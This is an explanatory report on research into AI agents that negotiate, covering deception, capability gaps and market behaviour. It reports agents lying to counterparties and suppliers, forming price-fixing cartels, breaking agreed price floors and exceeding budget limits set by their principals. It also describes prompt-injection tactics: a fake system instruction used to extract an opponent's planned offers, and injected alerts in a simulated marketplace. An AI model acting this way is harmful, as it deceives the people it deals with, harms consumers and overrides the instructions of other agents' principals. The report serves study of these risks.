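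Some of the fall in honesty scores may therefore reflect more extreme prices instead of more false statements. With one training method, the judge also rated the untrained seller less honest when it faced the trained buyer. That seller may have responded differently to a tougher opponent, or the judge may have read its messages differently. In the cleanest comparison, though, the trained buyer's score fell by 0.30 while the untrained seller's scores did not change significantly, so random variation in the judging probably does not explain the whole drop.

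### Telling an agent to deceive

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result for deceit in a conquest game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions. A player sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn, it can start a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent, and the two may agree on a truce, a joint attack or a gift of troops. Nothing enforces these agreements, and only one player can win.

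The players were six models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the standard prompt, the agent under study won 36 of 162 games (22.2%). The researchers then told it to use deception when necessary to convince the other players that moves in its own interest would also help them. From the same starting positions, it won 53 games (32.7%). A difference this large would be unlikely if the instruction had no effect (*p* = 0.017).

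The agent clearly followed the instruction. GPT-5.2 found deception in 83.0% of negotiations, up from 21.1%. It could read the agent's private reasoning when the agent had started the conversation. The share of promises the agent kept also fell, from 70.6% to 62.2%.

However, two prompts that didn't mention deception worked nearly as well. One told the agent to propose ambitious deals in its own favor, and the other told it to ask opponents for troops. Agents given either prompt won 30.9% of games, only three games fewer than the agent told to deceive. The prompt about troops left the deception rate almost unchanged at 22.9%. The deceitful agent also approached 1.75 opponents per game, compared with 1.51 for the standard agent. The instruction to deceive may have helped mainly by making a cooperative model pursue its own interests more actively.

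The 21.1% rate under the standard prompt shows that models also deceive without being told to, although this prompt was not neutral. The action for starting a conversation was called "collude", and the rules reminded the players that deals were non-binding. The judge's definition of deception also included hiding important intentions in bad faith, so an agent could count as deceptive without saying anything false.

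### How both results can be true

O'Neill and colleagues ran the same game with and without an instruction to deceive, so they could measure the instruction's effect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied what the agents knew and never compared lying agents with honest ones. Their informed agents lied and got less than half the surplus, but honest agents might have got even less. The result shows that an information advantage did not get agents the larger share, but it doesn't show whether lying helped or hurt them.

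Lies are also more useful in some games than in others. A seller of rice has no third party to turn the buyer against, and a careful buyer discounts the seller's claims about its limit as cheap talk. In the conquest game, two players often share a real interest in stopping a third, so an opponent has a good reason to listen. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, persuaded Blue to attack Yellow's other ally, Green, and pretended to forgive Blue after a betrayal. Yellow accepted Blue's help until the last turn, then betrayed Blue and won.

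The games also reward deception differently. A player who wins the conquest game loses nothing by having angered the others, so one well-timed betrayal can win the game. In the grocery sales, a lie about rice can earn the seller a few more cents or lose the seller the deal. Opponents may also matter, since agents in the conquest game faced a mix of strong and weak models, while those in the grocery sales faced copies of themselves.

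Neither paper ran a direct test, which would mean repeating the grocery sales with some agents instructed to tell the truth about their limits, others to withhold them and others to lie.

### Invented outside options

In the house negotiations described earlier, Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini made up an outside option 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%. People negotiating over the same house did so 3% of the time. The models' prompts did not suggest lying.

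The difference between the models and people may not be real. GPT-4.1 labeled the tactics in each turn, and the researchers grouped the labels into 12 categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, human reviewers averaged 0.62 with GPT-4.1's labels and 0.67 with each other. With rates this low, a few wrong labels could explain much of the gap.

Some of the inventions may also have been mistakes. Deceptive tactics, including made-up outside options, were more common when the prompt left out details about the house and recent sales nearby. With so little information, a model playing a buyer may mention another house simply because buyers usually have one in mind. Inventing a house is deception in the sense used here if the prompt states that the buyer has no other leads, but the purpose is unclear if the prompt doesn't mention them. Either way, a seller who believes the claim and lowers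 his price loses the same amount.

### Noticing when someone lies

A buyer in a two-party sale usually cannot check what the seller says. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model could check what it was told. The model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the others' reports. The model had no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

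As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. The experiment didn't involve negotiation, and the scout didn't adapt its lies to avoid detection, as a skilled negotiator might. But the results suggest that some models believe false claims even when they have the evidence to reject them.

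Making agents more suspicious would create a different problem. In another experiment, Anthropic gave four agents facts that together pointed to the right choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all shared favored the wrong choice, so the group had to listen to members who knew something the others didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A buyer's agent that disbelieves everything will similarly lose the car when the seller really does have another offer.

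### Price-fixing and broken promises

Agents can also talk to each other in ways that benefit them but harm people outside the conversation. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit.

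With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A rule against lying would not prevent this price matching, because the agents could do it without words and without deceiving each other.

Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has seen both collusion and deceit in a longer simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email each other.

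In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena, where all three paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. A single contest isn't enough to tell how much of Sol's lead came from breaking the agreement.

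Some models also lied to suppliers. Claude World, a website, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer and ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had in fact bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order. The supplier cut its price by 40%. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from a competing distributor and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

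These lies arose from a goal of making money, and the wording of that goal may have encouraged them. The headline of Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds "at all costs" to the instruction. A model may reasonably read that phrase as permission to lie, especially if it suspects the business is a simulation. A milder instruction to run the business well might produce fewer lies.

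The results don't settle whether the lies made these businesses more profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was less inclined to form cartels than earlier Claude models and also earned less. Its honesty may explain the lower earnings, but it also coped poorly with adversarial agents, according to a post collected by Backlist. In an April 2026 contest, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The claim comes from Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a model could win that contest without lying.

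## What stronger models take from weaker ones

In most experiments so far, each model bargained with a copy of itself, so neither side had the better negotiator. In a real market, the two sides will often use different models. A large retailer can pay for the best model available, while a shopper may rely on a small one that runs on a phone. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the two sides' models.

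### A larger total and a larger share

A stronger agent can take advantage of the other side and still leave it better off. Suppose again that the car buyer and seller could trade an early delivery date for garage storage. If both hide what they want, each gains $200, although the best trade would give them $800 to share. Now the seller switches to a stronger agent, which works out the best trade and keeps $560 for the seller. The buyer's share falls from 50% to 30%, but he gets $240, which is $40 more than before.

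In general, the weaker side comes out ahead if

new share × new total > old share × old total

Here the total doubles, so the buyer gains as long as his share stays above 25%. The open buyer in the earlier version got only 12.5%, so he was worse off than if nobody had found the best trade.

Whether the buyer gains or loses also depends on the comparison. His $240 is $40 more than he would get if both agents were weak, but $160 less than the $400 he might get if both were strong. When only the price is being negotiated, a stronger agent can increase the total gain only by saving deals that would otherwise fail.

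*SidConArena* (2026), a test in which agents trade resources in a shared economy, measures how much a model earns when every player is a copy of it and how well it does when it competes directly with other models. The two sets of results were related but not identical, so a model that earns a lot with its own copies doesn't necessarily beat its rivals.

### Where play becomes exploitative

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* measures the agents' total payoff separately from how they split it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues presented the results, from over 5,000 games and more than 30 models, at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In each game, the agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty or decided together which projects to fund.

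The researchers measured capability using ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The ratings reflect how much people like a model's answers, so they measure its bargaining skill only indirectly.

The Princeton thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compares each agent's payoff with a fair benchmark. For items and treaties, the benchmark is Nash's solution, which gives each side $400 in the storage example. A seller who keeps $560 takes $160 more than that. For shared projects, the benchmark is Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay according to how much they benefit. If a $900 project is worth $800 to one person and $400 to another, they pay $600 and $300. This kind of index measures only the outcome, so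 a seller who got $560 by luck scores the same as one who deceived the buyer.

More capable agents realized more of the available total, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Zhang and colleagues place the change from fair to exploitative play within the range of current leading models. One possible explanation is that weak agents waste so much that a better agent can earn more just by finding good trades, but once the buyer and seller are sharing the full $800, every extra dollar for one must come from the other.

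Treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games as the capability gap grew. This may be because parties can usually compromise on a treaty issue, so a weak negotiator who gives way loses only part of the issue's value, whereas an item goes entirely to one side. Still, the clearest signs of exploitation in the thesis were in item allocation and treaties. Stronger agents may have taken more than a fair share of a treaty without that share growing much as the gap widened.

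When money for shared projects was scarce, the agents struggled mainly to coordinate on what to fund. Totals also fell as the agents' interests became more opposed. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that under strong competition, more capability did not always bring better results. Preliminary trials suggest that stronger models can keep their advantage in groups of more than two agents, and sometimes increase it by forming coalitions.

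### Prices between unequal shopping agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, estimated how much a weak agent costs its principal. They collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and real estate, and had nine models negotiate over 50 of them. Both agents saw the retail price. The seller also saw a wholesale cost estimated by GPT-4o and was told never to sell below it. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself.

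The experiment compared three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, which served as the strong model. The results below come from 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
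| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Sellers lost more than buyers did by using a weak agent. The price changes in the last column mostly reflect real estate, because the average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million. Newer models have overtaken all nine, including DeepSeek-R1, so the gaps may differ in size for current agents.

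The 14% is the fall in price, though both the paper and Stanford HAI describe it as lost profit. Profit falls much more. A Toyota Camry in the study has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. At the average discount agreed between two strong agents, it sells for $25,346 and the seller makes $3,750. At the average discount GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1, it sells for $22,311 and the seller makes $715, or 81% less.

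Getting a good price on each sale didn't guarantee the highest total profit. OpenAI's o3 was the best at getting favorable prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals as a seller. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but lost many sales. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

#### How a 2% gap adds up

A buyer could easily miss a 2% loss on a single purchase. Suppose a dealer would normally pay about $10,000 for a used car, but pays $200 more on average because his agent is weak. Prices also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $1,000. If that variation follows a bell curve, he still has a 42% chance of paying less than $10,000 for any one car.

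Over *n* cars, the two effects grow at different rates:

expected loss = 200*n*

standard deviation of luck = 1,000√*n*

After 400 cars, the expected loss is $80,000 and the standard deviation is only $20,000. The dealer now has about one chance in 30,000 of coming out even or better. If he normally makes $1,000 on each car, the weak agent costs him a fifth of his profit.

A dealer with good records could discover this by comparing agents, but a household that buys a car every few years could not. Across many households, the same loss would add up to a large transfer to sellers. The prices in this example are simulated, but a trial with real goods also found a gap between Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku.

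### Agents that hurt their own principals

Some agents in the shopping study broke the limits their principals had set. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. The corresponding rates were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and 2.2% and 0.7% for GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1's rates would be a problem for a firm that makes thousands of purchases.

Most breaches of the agents' limits happened when the buyer's budget was low. When the budget was below the seller's cost, no deal could satisfy both limits, so both agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B, as the seller, instead accepted a loss almost 18.5% of the time. No buyer went over a budget that was at or above the retail price. Some of the recorded breaches may be errors by GPT-4o, which extracted prices from the conversations and judged whether the buyer had accepted.

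Some buyers with large budgets instead paid more than the retail price. In conversations the researchers examined, this often began when the seller asked about the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price toward that figure. These sales come close to strategic exploitation, because the seller learned the buyer's limit, based its offer on it and gained. But the seller only had to ask a question, and the buyer could have prevented the loss by refusing to pay more than the listed price. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way.

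Buyers with more to spend also got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points. Zhu, Sun and colleagues suggest that agents with large budgets stop bargaining once the price is affordable. That may be true, but part of the difference comes from the budget limit itself. A buyer with $22,000 needs a discount of at least 18% to buy the $26,995 Camry within budget, while a buyer with $30,000 needs none. Comparing budgets of 100% and 120% of the retail price would avoid this problem, since neither requires a discount.

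### Different models, different habits

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) paired six newer models in three games from NegotiationArena. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the sales game, an item cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself.

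Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general tests. A single ranking of models would leave out these differences between roles, so a firm would need to know whether its agent will buy or sell.

The researchers also had Claude and Gemini bargain with copies of themselves while the surplus varied from 10 to 90 units. Sellers did better when the surplus was small and buyers when it was large, with the advantage switching at about 50 units for Claude and 65 for Gemini. If the extra surplus came from a higher value to the buyer, the seller may have failed to notice it and asked for a similar price each time. Sellers' opening prices did tend to cluster at round numbers, especially 50, across a range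 of costs.

In the second game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. If the sum was $100, as in NegotiationArena's standard version of the game, GPT-4.1 mini averaged less than $17. Gemini's payoffs as proposer were noticeably higher than those of the other models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well in the third game, in which two players swap items and try to maximize their total resources. Each player's score is the change in the number of items it holds. Swaps don't create items, so one player's gain is always the other's loss, and Gemini could gain only when its partners accepted swaps that lowered their own scores. A player who understood the scoring would never give five items for three. But the goal in the prompt was vague, and some partners may have preferred a more varied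 collection to a larger one.

### Why the stronger model wins

A stronger model might get a larger share because it reasons better about the other side, because it opens with a better price, or because the weaker model makes mistakes. The three studies had useful controls, but none was designed to separate these causes.

| Study | Main controls | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Varied capability, reasoning length, number of agents and competition | Which abilities give higher-rated models their advantage |
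| Ríos and colleagues | Same limits for every pairing in the sales game, with both roles | Whether a different opening price would change the result |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Same products and budgets, with both roles, and a test within one model family | How much of the gap comes from the weak agent's mistakes |

#### Mistakes by the weaker side

The best evidence that mistakes matter comes from swapping opponents in the shopping study. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points. Strong buyers got about the same discount from GPT-3.5 as weak buyers did, which suggests they had not found a clever way to exploit it.

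DeepSeek-R1's gain from GPT-3.5 still counts as exploitation in the sense used here, because it came from a weakness in the seller's reasoning. But a buyer could have made most of that gain without any strategy. A firm could therefore prevent some of the worst losses with a simple rule that blocks any sale below cost.

#### Opening prices

Ríos and colleagues found that the seller's first price was a good predictor of the final price. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself, with the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. They rescaled every price so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's value. The rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that both prices rank the games in exactly the same order.

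These figures probably overstate the effect of the opening price. Suppose a seller opened at 55 and sold at 50 in every game, whatever the limits were. The rescaled opening and final prices would still tend to rise and fall together, because the same limits go into both calculations. A seller with higher costs also has good reason to open and settle higher, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game. To measure anchoring properly, the researchers would have to assign opening prices at random.

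The effect is plausible, because the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues also suggested that opening prices matter. But the 100-game test used copies of the same model on both sides, so it doesn't show that Gemini beat weaker models by opening with better prices.

#### Better strategic reasoning

Zhang and colleagues varied how much reasoning a model could write before it acted, and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve its results. This is evidence against strategic reasoning being the main cause, because if it were, a model should do better when it can reason more. However, extra reasoning may not help a model that can't identify what to reason about.

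Reading the other side accurately doesn't seem to be enough either, which fits the gap between inference and strategy in the earlier experiments. Of the 13 models in *TERMS-Bench*, Grok 4.20 made the smallest errors about what kind of seller it faced but earned only a middling surplus. All 13 earned less when the seller's messages contained informative cues. For example, friendly messages led them to concede too much.

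In many of these results, models with greater general ability also bargained better. In the shopping study, negotiation scores correlated at 0.93 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Differences between companies can't explain this pattern, because all six models belong to one family. However, larger models are usually also better at arithmetic and at following instructions, so they may have got better prices by making fewer mistakes, by using better strategy, or both.

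In other settings, a model's ability doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), even the most powerful of six models sometimes lost to weaker ones. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found that the small Granite 4.1 3B beat models with 24 to 70 billion parameters in a bidding game where the right move is always to bid one's true value. Meta's Llama models were among the best in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but not in Chicken. In the supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's capability rank.

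Training a model to bargain can also matter more than its general ability. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way extracted more than twice as much surplus as far larger models, including GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting. A shopper with the newest general-purpose assistant could therefore still lose to a cheaper agent that a retailer has trained on its own sales.

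Researchers could test the three causes directly by rerunning the same negotiations with one change at a time. They could first block deals that break either side's limits, which would remove the worst mistakes, and then give both models the same opening prices. If the stronger model still took a larger share, and took less when it could not learn about its opponent, strategic reasoning would be the most likely explanation.

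## The MIT negotiation competition, and tactics that work only on software

In February 2025, MIT researchers held a negotiation competition in which every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and only the entrants' prompts differed. The experiments on unequal opponents instead varied the models and kept the instructions much the same. The competition's results appeared in the journal PNAS in June 2026, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of that paper, gives the detailed figures.

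### How the competition worked

Of the 278 participants, 254 entered a preliminary round and 197 entered the final. They practiced by having their agents haggle over a used lamp, then submitted an agent for a scenario they had not seen, the sale of a used table. In the final, one prompt had to work for both sides of three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. That makes 197 × 196, or 38,612, negotiations per scenario, and 180,098 in total with the 64,262 from the preliminary round.

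The organizers put a standard preface before each entrant's prompt, telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behavior on the advice that followed. They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it was cheap and partly because, in pilot tests, it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models. This makes it easier to trace a result to the prompt, but it also means the agents were unusually obedient.

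In the chair sale, a furniture store would pay the seller $40 and would sell the buyer a similar chair for $120, so a deal between them had a surplus of $80. The value an agent claimed was the difference between the price and its own outside option, so a seller who got $100 claimed $60. A failed negotiation counted as zero. In the two contract negotiations, each side earned up to 3,500 points depending on the terms, or 500 points if they didn't agree. The value created was the sum of both sides' points.

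The organizers also counted the messages each deal took and measured the counterparty's satisfaction by having the opposing agent answer a standard questionnaire about the fairness of the negotiation, the relationship, the outcome and the process. To check whether a model's answers are meaningful, the researchers had an AI agent read transcripts of earlier negotiations and rate them from the viewpoint of a human participant. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with the participants' own, where 1 would be a perfect match, so an agent's questionnaire answers are only a rough guide to whether a person would have been satisfied.

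Two of these measures mostly depended on whether the agents reached a deal. In the employment negotiation, a deal was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, with a standard deviation of less than 90, while a failure was worth 1,000. Satisfaction after a completed chair sale was nearly always close to 5.7, although the prices varied widely. Failed sales pulled the average down to 4.96. An agent could therefore score well on both measures by nearly always reaching a deal.

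### What warmth and dominance did

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (forceful pursuit of one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores largely matched the model's.

The table shows how much more or less an agent earned with 60 extra points of warmth or dominance, calculated from the preprint's regression coefficients.

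| Negotiation | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$7.20 | −$7.20 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Used chair | +$3.60 | no clear effect | +$3.60 | +$4.80 |
| Employment contract | +134 points | −40 points | no clear effect | +34 points |
| Rental contract | +271 points | −107 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

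Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals in all four negotiations. Dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate. In the chair sale, 60 extra points of warmth would raise a 60% deal rate to about 73%. The preprint heavily rounds the coefficient behind this estimate, so the true figure could be between 67% and 79%.

Whether warm negotiators do better than cold ones therefore depends on whether failed negotiations are counted. Suppose a cold car seller gains $1,100 per sale and closes 60% of his negotiations, while a warm one gains $900 and closes 80%. The cold seller gains $200 more per completed sale, but when failures are included, he averages $660 per negotiation and the warm seller averages $720.

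A principal should normally count the failures, since they cost money. But a seller with a queue of other buyers loses little when one walks away, so he can be colder. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). The car buyer who starts a new job on Monday is in that position.

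The comparison of completed deals may also make warm agents look softer than they are. If a warm agent closes deals with stubborn opponents where a cold agent would fail, those deals will tend to be less profitable, which lowers its average even if it concedes nothing extra to other opponents.

Warmth and dominance explained 1% or less of the variation in what an agent earned in a single negotiation, but they mattered more over hundreds of negotiations. The 271 points in the rental contract exceed the standard deviation of agents' average scores (208).

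These are correlations, because entrants chose their own styles. Some cold prompts were also bad prompts. One entrant told the agent only to be the worst negotiator possible, and that prompt scored 0 on both scales. If careful entrants tended to write warmer prompts, some of the apparent benefit of warmth comes from their care. A better test would add the same few friendly sentences to a random half of the prompts.

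Warmth also helped the other side more than the agent that showed it. In the rental negotiation, 60 extra points of warmth went with about 270 more points for the agent and 390 more for its opponent, and the opponent also gained more than the agent in the other three negotiations. On average, then, agents did not gain from warmth at the other side's expense. The entrants seem to have expected little from it. After seeing their preliminary results, the 157 who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant on average.

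#### A ruthless agent and a friendly one

An agent called The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, and had been prompted to lie and manipulate. In one chair sale, it turned down $120 and insisted on $140, although it had twice told the buyer that the store would pay it only $40. The buyer went to the store instead. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from this one, so it struggled to claim value.

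Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt told it to build rapport, ask about the other side's needs and use anything the other side accidentally revealed. It sold the chair and a small cushion for $126 to a buyer who had already mentioned a similar chair for $120. Ignoring the cushion, the buyer would have saved $6 by going to the store, so the seller took more than the whole surplus. An agent can evidently be friendly while exploiting the other side. However, the preprint found no sign that warmth and dominance strengthened each other's effects across all agents.

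The buyer's mistake also shows that GPT-4o-mini was a weak negotiator. In another chair sale, the seller asked for $100, and the buyer mentioned the store's price of $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Style may matter less between agents that can tell whether they want a higher or lower price.

### Private reasoning before each message

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Its prompt instructed it to analyze its role and goals, the importance of each term, its price range and walk-away point, and the other side's likely priorities. The agent then wrote a short plan covering its opening, arguments, concessions and bottom line. The prompt also included measures to hide this material from the other agent. NegoMate came first in points earned, second in counterparty satisfaction and third in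 value created.

In one chair sale, NegoMate privately planned to go no lower than $100. It sold the chair for $100, which gave it 75% of the surplus. Even with this plan, the agent at one point mistakenly said it accepted an offer of $100 when the buyer had just offered $90.

Human negotiators prepare in a similar way, but few would repeat all of that preparation before each of nearly 400 negotiations. The advantage is probably smaller now, since many newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. Because NegoMate was a single entry, we can't tell whether it succeeded because of the reasoning or the good negotiation advice in its prompt.

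Private reasoning is a new technique, but it fits easily into bargaining theory. The agent uses it to work out a better offer, which the other side is still free to judge and refuse.

### Prompt injection as a negotiating tactic

Prompt injection is text written to make another AI system follow the writer's instructions instead of its principal's. The agent Inject+Voss used a fake system instruction to obtain its opponents' planned offers. In one chair sale, the buyer opened at $100. After receiving the injected text, it listed the offers it planned to make next, ending at $120. Inject+Voss immediately accepted $120 and took the entire $80 surplus.

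The buyer had already mentioned the store's price in its first message, so a careful seller could have guessed the buyer's limit. The injection was more useful because it got the buyer to offer that limit before any bargaining.

Inject+Voss also had a more ordinary tactic, based on advice from the negotiation author Chris Voss. When an opponent didn't reveal its offers, the agent answered every proposal with a stock question inviting it to reconsider. The agent accepted only after the opponent had repeated the same offer five times. It came second in value claimed, but the competition results can't separate the effect of the injection from the effect of stalling.

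The organizers' overall ranking counted both the value an agent claimed and the impression it left. Inject+Voss was in the bottom 12% for counterparty satisfaction, which lowered its overall position. Vaccaro and colleagues take the low ratings as evidence that exploitative tactics damage relationships even between programs. But satisfaction depended mostly on whether there was a deal, so stalling could have lowered the ratings by causing more negotiations to fail, even if the injection itself caused no dissatisfaction.

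Outside a competition, negotiators don't lose points for leaving the other side dissatisfied, so a seller who will never meet the buyer again keeps the $80. A supplier who wants another order next month risks losing it, but only if the buyer's firm finds out what happened. In the sample sale, the buyer's agent answered the request cheerfully, and nothing in its messages suggests that it noticed anything wrong.

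### A market with many sellers

The MIT agents always faced one opponent at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which a customer's agent can choose among many businesses. The agent searches for suitable sellers, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for the one it picks. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

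Each customer wants certain items and features, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing. The customer's gain is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The simulation sets the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that usually costs $11, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. If the agent buys it for $10 at a suitable restaurant, the customer gains $12. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $10.

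GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when their search tool always returned the three best matches. The leading companies' models did worse with an ordinary search tool, but they still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. The agents could ask about features such as seating, which the rule ignored.

#### Persuasion and injection

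The researchers then let a business use dishonest text to attract customers' agents. Three of the tactics were familiar from human selling: fake awards and certificates, invented reviews and claims of popularity, and frightening claims about competitors. The other two were prompt injections. One was disguised as an instruction to choose a particular restaurant, and the other as an emergency alert that falsely accused competing restaurants. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities to manipulation across the models they tested, all released in 2025 or earlier.

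In a two-party sale, a successful injection costs the buyer part of the surplus. In a market, it can also send the buyer to a seller who doesn't meet their needs, so the purchase is worth less than its price. Honest restaurants also lose, because customers' agents may never contact them.

#### Taking the first offer

Sellers could benefit from the agents' weaknesses without using dishonest text. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as making a better offer.

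Rubinstein's bargaining game also rewards the party that goes first, but only because the other side loses by waiting. An agent in the marketplace could have waited for a second proposal and lost almost nothing. A seller who profits from the agent's haste is exploiting a weakness in how it decides, even if the proposal is entirely true.

The bias may also explain why extra choice hurt customers. When the search tool returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o. Larger sets of results cut the gains by as much as 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better purchases. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals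 may then arrive first. In economic theory, more sellers usually benefit buyers, but that depends on buyers comparing offers.

### Why bargaining theory offers no defense against injection

A false claim of an award is cheap talk, so a careful buyer's agent gives it little weight or asks for proof. An agent that is fooled anyway needs the better judgment that game theory describes.

An injected instruction works before the agent reaches that stage. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the counterparty's messages as text, and it may mistake a seller's sentence for an order from its principal. If it does, it doesn't evaluate whether the sentence is true or whom it benefits. Walsh says language models are vulnerable because they are designed to follow instructions, and adds that a person would probably recognize such a request as inappropriate.

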